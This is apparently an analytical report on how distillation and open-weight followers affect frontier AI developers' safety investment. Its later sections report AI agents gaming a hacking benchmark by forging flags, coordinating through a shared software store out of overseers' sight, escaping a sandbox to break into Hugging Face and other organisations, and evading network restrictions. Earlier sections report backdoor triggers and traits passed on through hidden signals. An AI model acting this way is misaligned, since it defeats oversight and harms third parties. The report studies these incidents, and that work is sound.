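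Later players also knew more about AI risk, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and their games tended to focus on the harder problems of racing and coordination. That probably made the games more useful as training but harder to use as evidence, because players who already know the argument that close competition makes developers careless may act it out. The games can suggest moves that a formal model has left out, but researchers can't use them to reliably estimate how much less a leader would spend on safety if its rival were four months closer.

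### What a student model learns from its teacher

Experiments on copying don't have this problem, because researchers can train the copy and test it directly. They call the model being distilled the teacher and the model trained on its outputs the student. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, describes an internal study of how cybersecurity skill passes from teacher to student.

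OpenAI trained two student models from the same pretrained model, using a teacher model's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. One student learned from the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that a user would normally see. The other learned from the teacher's exact reasoning. Because both students started from the same model, comparing them shows how much the exact reasoning adds.

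After this training, the student that had learned from the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*. OpenAI then trained the students further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that the same student was then ahead only with the largest amount of computing power tested, and that the student that had seen only summaries did better with smaller amounts.

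OpenAI concludes that protecting a model's reasoning can limit the spread of skills useful for cyberattacks. The results support this for a follower that does little training of its own or can use a lot of computing power for each answer. The support is much weaker for a follower with a good training programme and modest computing power, which may lose little by seeing only summaries of the reasoning. The protection seems to have become very effective. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to recover the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 percent of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. So a leader that hides its model's reasoning may lose a good deal of outside scrutiny and still not slow its most capable followers very much.

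The comparison is about capability. OpenAI, like the Frontier Model Forum, also says that a student can acquire the teacher's skills without the teacher's safeguards, but that claim rests mainly on how safeguards work. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers, and a student trained on the answers doesn't receive those programs. A teacher may also refuse to help with an attack, but if a student is trained only on the teacher's ordinary coding work, its training data contains no such refusals. The student can still learn about software flaws from that work and use them in an attack.

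One comparison of finished models fits this account. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* reports that Yong and colleagues (2026) found Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused fewer requests related to weapons of mass destruction and explosives than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did. But Moonshot may have chosen weaker safeguards, so the comparison doesn't show that copying caused the difference.

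### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student model can also acquire traits that nobody meant to teach it. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to the trait and trained a student on the numbers, after which the student also preferred owls. According to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, the students named the teacher's preferred animal more than 60 percent of the time, against about 12 percent in the comparison case.

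Cloud and colleagues call this subliminal learning. It also worked with a teacher that showed broadly misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what its developers intend, and with computer code or mathematical reasoning in place of the number sequences. It happened only when the teacher and the student had the same base model, or base models that behaved alike. (A base model is the model that a developer starts from before giving it more specialised training.)

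A toy example shows why the shared starting point could matter. Suppose a model has two adjustable parameters, $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. Its output on number tasks is $a+b$, and its liking for owls is $b$. Someone makes the teacher like owls by raising $b$ to 1, which also changes the teacher's output on number tasks from 0 to 1. The student starts with both parameters at zero and learns to match that output by reducing the error

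$$(a+b-1)^2.$$

Because $a$ and $b$ affect the error equally, the usual training method changes them by equal amounts and stops when each is 0.5. The student now has half of the teacher's preference for owls, even though it was trained only on numbers. If the student had a different base model, in which number tasks depended on $a$ and some third parameter, the same training would leave $b$ at zero.

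Large language models are far more complicated, but Cloud and colleagues prove that the effect arises in neural networks under broad conditions and demonstrate it in a small, simple classifier.

How often the effect matters in practice is disputed. *Nature*'s press summary, published by Nature Asia, notes that the traits were simple, such as favourite animals and trees, and that the mechanism in language models remains unclear. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap training method that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones unchanged. Researchers have seen subliminal learning in open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, but the original work found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes models for customers, so outsiders can't easily check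 whether LoRA explains those results.

In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American models on finance outputs from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a commercial Chinese model. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 45 points higher for censorship on politically sensitive questions about China than on matched control questions. The trained models became better at financial reasoning but were no more censored than the American model they started from.

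Cloud and colleagues' condition would predict this, since the teacher and the students had different base models. The result is weaker evidence that a student can learn a teacher's skill without its flaws. A model trained on its own outputs reached the same finance score as one taught by DeepSeek's model, so the improvement may have come from the training method rather than the teacher's greater ability. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that offers AI to the finance industry and has a commercial interest in showing that such models are safe.

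Flaws in a teacher's actions may pass on more easily. Nexairi Mentis summarises an experiment by Dang and colleagues (2026) on a teacher with an unsafe habit of deleting things. The student learned the habit even though the training data had been filtered for keywords, and its deletion rate was 100 percent, compared with 5 percent for the baseline. A keyword filter can miss a pattern in which actions a model takes and in what order, so this result doesn't necessarily involve a hidden signal.

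### What a copy can reveal about the original

The evidence effect depends on which of the leader's flaws a copy shares. A follower that runs published or stolen weights has the same model, including its unnoticed flaws. A follower that distils the leader's outputs into its own base model probably gets the habits visible in those outputs but may get none of the hidden ones. Hidden flaws seem most likely to pass between models that share a base, such as a developer's large model and the smaller models distilled from it. The leader may therefore learn more about its hidden flaws from outsiders who study its published weights than from a rival whose distilled model does equally well in tests.

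Suppose a leader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its system has a particular hidden flaw. A follower searches its copy with a method that detects the flaw 80 percent of the time when present, and finds nothing. If the copy would certainly have inherited any such flaw, the leader should lower its estimate to about 5 percent. If the chance of inheriting it was one in four, the estimate should fall only to about 17 percent. A leader that treats a distilled model as an exact copy would be much too reassured by the clean result.

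Cloud and colleagues suggest that safety evaluations may need to examine where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves. If a follower shared this history along with its test results, the leader could better judge how far those results apply to its own system, but the follower might have to admit to copying.

The leader can learn about the danger its safeguards have to contain from tests of a copy that lacks them. Suppose researchers give such a copy 1,000 dangerous requests and it provides real help with 600. If the original has the same abilities, its safeguards must stop 600 harmful answers. If they miss 1 percent, 6 get through, and if they miss 10 percent, 60 do. Tests of the copy can't show how many the safeguards would miss, however many followers run them, because the copy doesn't have those safeguards. To measure that, someone has to test the leader's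 own system with its safeguards on, or a copy that reproduces them closely.

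## The AI industry: how leaders have responded to closer followers

Followers have stayed within months of the leading AI developers since at least 2023. If close followers make leaders less careful, signs should have appeared by now in the leaders' written safety rules, their testing or their willingness to stop training.

### How far behind followers are

In 2026, several organisations estimated the time lag between leading and follower developers, mostly by comparing the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Epoch AI used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes hacking tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), evaluated a DeepSeek model. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months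 behind on cyber* uses Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days.

| Estimate | Follower's model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | Best open-weight model on each day | 4 months |
| CAISI, April | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI, July, cyber only | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
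| Barry, October, cyber only | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

Epoch AI's four-month figure comes from a generous test. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the leading model wasn't significantly better. Because benchmark results are noisy, Epoch recalculates the index many times from resampled results and treats the open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the average lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind on the stricter test the day it came out.

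The average gap between the best open and closed models was eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so followers look further behind when the gap is measured by OpenAI's own progress. Epoch AI also thinks the true gap may be larger than its estimate, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which developers can't practise on, and leaders don't always release their best models.

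Followers got closer on AISI's tests. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as the best closed models from four months before. In longer simulated attacks on whole networks, it only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. But Barry's later estimate of the lag for Z.ai's next model is at the upper end of AISI's range. The Decoder reports that AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models.

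Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in general capability from January 2023 to October 2025. Its 2026 estimate is slightly longer, so it is not clear that imitation sped up that year. A shorter lag may therefore not explain why the leaders changed their safety practices in 2026.

Reports from late 2026 seem to conflict on whether followers are catching up. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes a narrowing gap in November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that Chinese developers could soon be nine months behind. It compares Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 points on a general index with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the index had recently changed in ways that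 hurt Chinese models.

An 18-point gap and a 93-day lag can both be right, because the lag is counted from the date the leader passed the follower's present level. When the leader makes another big jump, the gap in points and the time the follower needs to catch up grow immediately, but that date stays the same.

### What developers say about distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the source for the figure of 16 million exchanges that Toner described to the Senate. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic released a new model while it was monitoring MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model to begin copying its capabilities, though it still had to train its own model on the answers.

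*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the American think tank SCSP, adds a later accusation against Alibaba. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, about 640,000 a day, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That brought the total to at least 44.8 million exchanges through roughly 49,000 accounts. SCSP notes that these are one company's allegations and that nobody has independently verified the counts. It also accepts that Chinese developers have made real engineering advances, which benchmark scores can't distinguish from gains due to distillation.

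The number of exchanges is a poor guide to which firm is closest to the frontier. MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the exchanges in the February accusation and DeepSeek for less than 1 percent. Z.ai, whose models led the open-weight field in two of the cyber estimates, isn't among the four accused firms. It may have distilled other developers' models, escaped notice, or relied mostly on its own research.

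China's government rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the accusations to contain Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Tom's Hardware later reported that several leading Chinese developers also deny that distillation explains their progress. Others accuse the American companies of double standards, because those companies trained their own models on pirated books and web articles. The September article cites a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that Thinking Machines, an American developer, used Kimi K2.5 to produce early training data for one of its models. None of this contradicts Anthropic's counts, but it makes distillation look less unusual.

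Anthropic also has an interest in the argument because it supports American controls on chip exports. It argues that distillation helps Chinese developers keep up, which makes the controls look less effective than they are.

Anthropic's defences against copying also have drawbacks. The company has built systems to detect distillation and has tightened its checks on educational accounts, start-ups and security research programmes, because distillers often posed as these users. The staff who do this work can't spend those hours making the next model safer, and stricter checks may discourage some outsiders who would have found flaws. The defences are also incomplete, because a follower can buy records of a leader's model talking with legitimate users, whose activity wouldn't look suspicious.

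### Leaders' revenue

If close followers were taking most of the reward for being ahead, the leaders' sales should have suffered. *Three theses on AI value capture*, by Garicano and Saa-Requejo, explains why this might happen. A business can often switch AI suppliers by editing a setting, so cheap open-weight models limit what a leader can charge. In May 2026, MiniMax's most popular model cost \$1.15 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), while Claude Opus 4.6 cost \$25.

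But customers kept paying 22 times as much. The same essay reports that Anthropic expected its revenue to rise from \$4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to \$10.9 billion in the second. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August its sales were running at more than \$65 billion a year, and also judges the best open-weight models capable of many of the same coding tasks. OpenAI's annual rate passed \$40 billion that month (The Business Times, August 2026). For many customers, a model a few months behind was evidently a poor substitute. This fits Azoulay and colleagues' argument that a copier doesn't get the leader's complementary assets.

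The figures are hard to reconcile with a simple version of the investment effect, in which copying leaves leaders with too little money to pay for safety. But demand for AI was growing fast, and the leaders' revenue might have grown even faster with slower followers, so copying may still have cost them money. Margins were also thin. Anthropic expected an operating profit of about \$559 million in the second quarter, or 5 percent of revenue. If a closer follower had forced it to cut prices by 6 percent, with the same sales volume and costs, it would have made a loss.

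Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that leaders can't keep much profit anyway. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.4-fold a year, and a developer that stops investing to take profits soon falls behind. Even a developer whose revenue doubles in a quarter therefore has to weigh spending on safety against spending on the next training run.

Prices fell somewhat in November. Anthropic charged \$40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, down from \$50 for the previous version, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Cheap Chinese models may have contributed, since Alibaba's new Qwen4-Max cost \$4.50. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2 at the same price, which suggests the leaders were watching each other. Anthropic may also have found a cheaper way to run its model.

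### Safety rules that mention rivals

The most direct evidence for the investment effect is in developers' policies for handling dangerous capabilities, two of which make a leader's precautions depend partly on its rivals.

Since its second version, released in April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has allowed the company to relax a safeguard if another developer releases a system with a similarly dangerous capability and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing the safeguard wouldn't add much to the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

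The reasoning is sound for misuse. If 90 of 100 would-be attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model, OpenAI's safeguard stops only the other ten. The reasoning doesn't work for a system that might act dangerously by itself, because a rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own system any less likely to do so.

A follower came close to meeting this condition in 2026. On AISI's short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had treated, as a precaution, as its first model with "High" cyber capability in its February 2026 system card. AISI found that the safeguards of recent open-weight models barely hindered its tests. Yet OpenAI seems to have become stricter. The Free Press Journal reported in September that the public version of GPT-6 Astra, released that month, refused advanced cyber requests. But Astra was much more capable than GLM-5.2, so GLM-5.2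 gave OpenAI little reason to relax Astra's safeguards.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing development if its safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Under it, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). This closely resembles the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes only the precautions its lead allows.

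The rule shows that a leader's distance from its rivals can affect its stated willingness to stop, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of followers that copy. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic's best model when the policy changed was Claude Opus 4.6, with 155.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had 155.9 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 156.6, while the newest open-weight models from Moonshot and Z.ai had 148.2 and 146.6. On this measure Anthropic had no lead over its American rivals, so the condition for a pause would not have been met even if every Chinese developer had been two years behind.

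### What else changed in the safety frameworks

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of these documents from seven developers. For each commitment in the older version, he recorded whether the newer one kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. He then checked whether a reader could learn about each important change from the developer's own account of the revision.

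Excluding entirely new commitments, 75 percent of the important changes weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to a less prominent document. Where the developer had published an account of its changes, 64 percent of the important ones were missing or described only vaguely, and 30 percent were missing entirely. Developers were more likely to leave out changes that weakened a commitment than changes that strengthened one.

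| Revision | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| OpenAI, beta version to version 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 |

Some of the changes directly concern safety investment. In its beta version, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but version 2 left this to the company's discretion. Anthropic dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Zhu found neither change in the companies' published accounts of the changes they had made.

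If pressure from rivals explains the weakening, frontier developers should have weakened their commitments most. In Zhu's counts for all twelve revisions, 89 percent of Anthropic's and OpenAI's changes to existing commitments weakened them in one of these ways, compared with about 61 percent at the other five developers. But the figure for Google DeepMind, which is also at the frontier, is 58 percent. Anthropic's early policies also contained far more commitments than anyone else's, so it had more to loosen.

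The counts give a minor edit the same weight as the loss of a promise to pause, and Zhu doesn't try to explain why developers made the changes. He was the only human coder. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round and did the repeat coding that tested its reliability. Their codings often differed on whether an account had mentioned a change clearly enough, but much less on whether the change was a weakening.

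A company can also weaken its written safety framework and still do more safety work. The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), notes that 12 companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management was still voluntary. A framework with fewer firm promises may be stricter than no framework.

### Money, staff and time for testing

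Spending would be better evidence than promises, but the leading developers don't regularly publish how much money, computing power or staff they devote to safety. Most of what is known about testing time comes from employees and outside testers. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that some testers had less than a week to check OpenAI's o3 model before its release, compared with six months for GPT-4.

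The timing fits the investment effect. Three months earlier, DeepSeek had released R1, which brought the best Chinese model to within about three points of the best American one, the smallest gap on any date in SCSP's chart. But OpenAI was also racing Google and Anthropic. And a shorter test may not mean less safety work, because automated tests can check more in a week than they once could, and a company that releases models more often may change less in each one. Without figures for the whole period, one short test is weak evidence about whether safety investment fell.

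### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence against a strong investment effect is that leaders with close followers stopped some of their work in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. OpenAI then put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its newest models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

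In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training. The Press Trust of India reported that month that OpenAI responded by pausing other training and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported, also in September, that the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

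OpenAI made these decisions while open-weight followers were a few months behind and Anthropic was about level with it, even though the decisions probably cost it some revenue. They are hard to explain if a close rival always forces a leader to keep going. Anthropic paused after it had stopped promising to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead, so its written policy was a poor guide to its behavior.

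But the pauses were short. Two weeks is about an eighth of a four-month lag, and a smaller share of the time followers need to catch up if they depend on copying. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new flagship. The pauses therefore show that leaders could withstand a delay of weeks. Bostrom's example of a safety method that takes six months would be a much harder test.

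The incidents also made stopping less of a sacrifice. A developer whose agents have just broken into another company may lose customers or face new rules if it carries on. A leader that finds a problem privately doesn't face that pressure, but would lose just as much time by stopping.

### The case for pacing

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September, between the two rounds of pauses. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to only the first of these without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised to match that commitment.

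The order makes sense if leaders think that slowing down alone would set them back too far. Working with evaluators takes some staff time but doesn't require a company to fall behind. Evaluators could also provide the information that firms need before slowing down together, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. The steps that would make a company lose its position all depend on rivals doing the same.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, ETV Bharat reported in September 2026. He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. If developers will delay dangerous releases on their own, they have less need to agree on a common speed. Voluntary delays offer some protection against dangers that a developer finds before release, but they don't give anyone more time to look for the others.

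Another objection is that restraint protects the companies already in front. If leaders agree to advance more slowly, each can spend less on training and earn money from its existing models for longer. They would escape the problem Garicano and Saa-Requejo describe, that leaders can never stop and collect their profits. If they also persuade governments to restrict chips and distillation, followers can't use the slowdown to catch up. Customers would then pay more, and fewer independent developers would have strong models to study.

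This objection is stronger against some kinds of restraint than others. If leaders slow down while followers remain free to copy, the leaders lose ground, so slowing down benefits them mainly when something also holds the followers back. In August 2026, the rules tended to restrain leaders more than followers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that a voluntary White House review covered certain closed frontier models but apparently no open ones.

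A proposal that a company makes for selfish reasons can still make the frontier safer. But the objection is a good reason to ask what the leaders would give up. A leader that lets evaluators in or publishes safety findings gives something up and helps others. Limits on distillation protect the leader's income, whether or not it spends that income on safety.

### Why the record is hard to interpret

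Leaders respond to one another at least as much as to the followers that copy them. In Epoch AI's data for May 2026, the best models from Google and Anthropic were within about three points of OpenAI's best, while open-weight models were on average eight points behind the frontier. In November, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days. If OpenAI shortens its testing, the most likely reason is competition from another leader, which would exist even if nobody could distil a model.

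Regulation changed at the same time as the competition. California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework. Firm promises become riskier for a company once a regulator can use them against it, so Anthropic would have had a reason to loosen its policy's wording in February whatever its followers were doing. Anthropic published its accusations about distillation on 23 February, and its revised policy took effect the next day. It must have prepared both well in advance, so the timing doesn't show that the accusations led to the revision.

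The lag also depends on how fast the leader moves. If the capability gap stays the same, a leader that doubles its speed halves the lag. A leader that cuts its precautions to go faster could therefore shorten the lag even if copying hasn't changed. Someone comparing lag with caution would find less caution when the lag was short, and might wrongly blame imitation.

Better evidence could come from an event that slows followers for reasons unrelated to the leaders' safety work. The United States tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese firms in late 2026, and Tom's Hardware reported that Z.ai postponed releases as a result. If the lag does grow to nine months and the investment effect is strong, we would expect leaders to test for longer and put more of their computing power into safety. The comparison won't isolate the effect of the chip rules, because the leaders strengthened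 their defences against distillation in the same months. It also requires developers to start publishing how many days they test each finished model and what share of their computing power goes to safety research.

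## The AI industry: what followers and open models have taught the frontier

Followers could make up for some of the safety investment they discourage by finding dangers that leaders have missed. This works only if someone learns something from a follower's model, or from any open model, and a leader uses it. It is easy to find people studying open models but much harder to trace a result from one of those models into a leader's system.

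### The argument over access

Andy Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* makes the case for wide access: "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Universities made many of the discoveries behind modern AI, but he says they now have almost no access to the best systems. He thinks that if AI could threaten the whole species, more of the best researchers should be studying the danger.

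AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds that people who have a model's weights can look for concealed failures, such as a tendency to write code with hidden security holes. By August 2025, developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen models. But someone who adapts a model to legal work may learn nothing about its safety, and if they do learn something, the leading developer may never hear of it.

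AI Frontiers also accepts much of the opposing case, including that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to recall. But the commentary argued that the best models of the time gave attackers only negligible help, so there was little evidence that open models had raised the risk of catastrophe. That argument is much weaker now, because in July 2026 OpenAI's agents combined previously unknown software flaws to break into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), many other models, including open ones, will soon have comparable abilities.

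The risk of misuse may be a good reason to keep a model's weights private. Researchers can still query the model through its developer's service, but defences against copying can make the results unreliable. Konwinski describes an Anthropic policy, since reversed, that could worsen answers to users who seemed to be training a competing model, without telling them. A safety researcher whose queries looked like attempts to copy the model might have unknowingly published findings about a worse version than ordinary customers used.

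### Results from small open models

One of the clearer examples of frontier developers learning from an open model comes from an experiment in automated research. Anthropic had its Claude models search for ways to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Claude read the literature, proposed a method, trained a model with it, tested the result and tried again. Anthropic measured how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score each method closed. For example, if a model scores 60 out of 100, a method that raises the score to 90 closes 75 percent of the gap.

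For deception, Claude worked on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Claude closed 85 percent of the gap on average. Six experienced human researchers proposed methods that closed 20 percent, though they couldn't test and revise their ideas as Claude could. Across the ten kinds of misbehaviour, Claude's best methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones it used in its search.

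Anthropic then gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model that hadn't yet gone through most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours and closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. But this was a new search, not a reuse of the fix from Gemma. It therefore shows that the research method worked on both small open models and a frontier one, which is weaker than showing that a particular fix carried over. Gemma also comes from Google, a leader, so the experiment shows a benefit of open weights and not of imitation.

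Published research probably reaches leaders more often than such traces suggest. For example, 98 percent of Claude's proposals for fixing sycophancy used a single published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. However, some of the literature Claude draws on may come from the leaders themselves.

*Position* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) collects more direct evidence that fixes can move between models. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, and adding a suitable list, called a steering vector, can change how it behaves. Oozeer and colleagues took a Qwen model with half a billion parameters and a planted flaw that made it misbehave whenever a trigger appeared. They found a steering vector that almost stopped the misbehavior, then trained a small network to translate it for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama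 model with 3 billion. In both, the translated vector cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100 percent to below 5 percent.

Lee and colleagues used a simpler translation, based on how two models represent the same words. They moved seven steering vectors from Llama models with 1 or 3 billion parameters into one with 8 billion, where the vectors worked as well as ones made for the larger model. Outsiders could make the original vectors on an open model for very little money. Only someone with access to the leader's internals could translate them, so the leader would have to want the result.

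Open models can also help explain a phenomenon that researchers first see in a leader's model. One example is subliminal learning, in which a teacher model passes hidden traits to a student model. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) cite research on subliminal learning when they recommend that developers disclose whether their internal models belong to the same family as their public ones. This disclosure would make it easier to trace behaviour from one generation to the next.

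Counting safety papers by the type of model they study would show how much safety research depends on open models, but not how often leading developers use the results. Measuring that would require those developers to record which outside findings led them to change a system.

### Small models that leaders would release

Upadhyay and colleagues want governments to make leading developers help with this. After releasing a frontier model, a developer would have one to three months to publish the weights of a small "analog" with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters. The developer would train the analog on the same data and then distil the large model into it. Researchers could study the analog to find flaws and fixes, and the developer could apply their findings to the original.

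This idea is attractive because it could produce evidence without much imitation. An analog has the same training data as the original, so it should resemble the original more closely than a rival's copy does. But it would be too weak to take many of the leader's customers. Followers might still learn something from the training scripts that developers would have to publish.

Cost isn't a serious objection to building an analog. Upadhyay and colleagues estimate that one with 8 billion parameters would cost about \$93,000, roughly 0.1 percent of a frontier model's training budget. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions, and the analog's share of that would be even smaller.

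The evidence that findings would transfer is much weaker. An analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than the original, while the steering experiments transferred between models that differed in size by at most eightfold. A 200-fold gap is about two and a half eightfold jumps. If each jump kept 90 percent of a fix's effect, about 76 percent would survive, but nobody has shown that the loss stays constant. Oozeer, who led one of the main experiments, also co-wrote the proposal, so independent tests on much larger models would be especially useful.

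Upadhyay and colleagues expect transfer to continue because models' internal representations seem to become more alike as the models grow. The argument is reasonable for methods that act on a concept, such as toxicity, which small and large models both represent. It is weaker for failures that depend on abilities a small model lacks. A small analog of the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack would probably have failed at the hacking, so nobody studying it would have seen what the larger model did next. The proposed rule also wouldn't have required an analog, because OpenAI never meant to release that model.

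### What OpenAI's accident taught Anthropic

The reports on that attack are the clearest case of one developer's evidence changing another's practice. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking ability on a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a string of characters known as a flag. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible.

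OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. But the agents could all install software from the same internal store, and some began leaving messages there for others to find. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack.

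METR and Redwood read the agents' written reasoning and concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Press accounts had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce any flag without solving the task. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flag, although OpenAI's scorer made no such check.

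Hiding the answers more carefully wouldn't have stopped agents that already had them. It would probably help other developers more to remove impossible tasks and train models to stop when they can't find a permitted solution. OpenAI is now training its models to stop or ask for clarification when a task is broken.

OpenAI also published details of its failures. One of its teams had noticed an agent using the message board in late May, but the people who dealt with a related security problem in early July didn't understand how important that was. OpenAI had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning but hadn't turned them on for these tests. It later found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Any developer can use this account as a checklist for its own internal tests.

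OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, and Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs, as Fortune (2026) reported, and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest had gone unnoticed for about three months. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's account of the incidents suggests its own systems would ever have caught them. They may have done so eventually, but OpenAI's disclosure clearly brought the discovery forward. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encourages other laboratories to carry out similar reviews.

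Several of Anthropic's later changes match what had gone wrong at OpenAI.

| Problem in OpenAI's tests | Change at Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Agents used unknown flaws to escape a sealed environment | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal hacking tests |
| Monitors weren't running | A classifier that blocks escape attempts as they happen |
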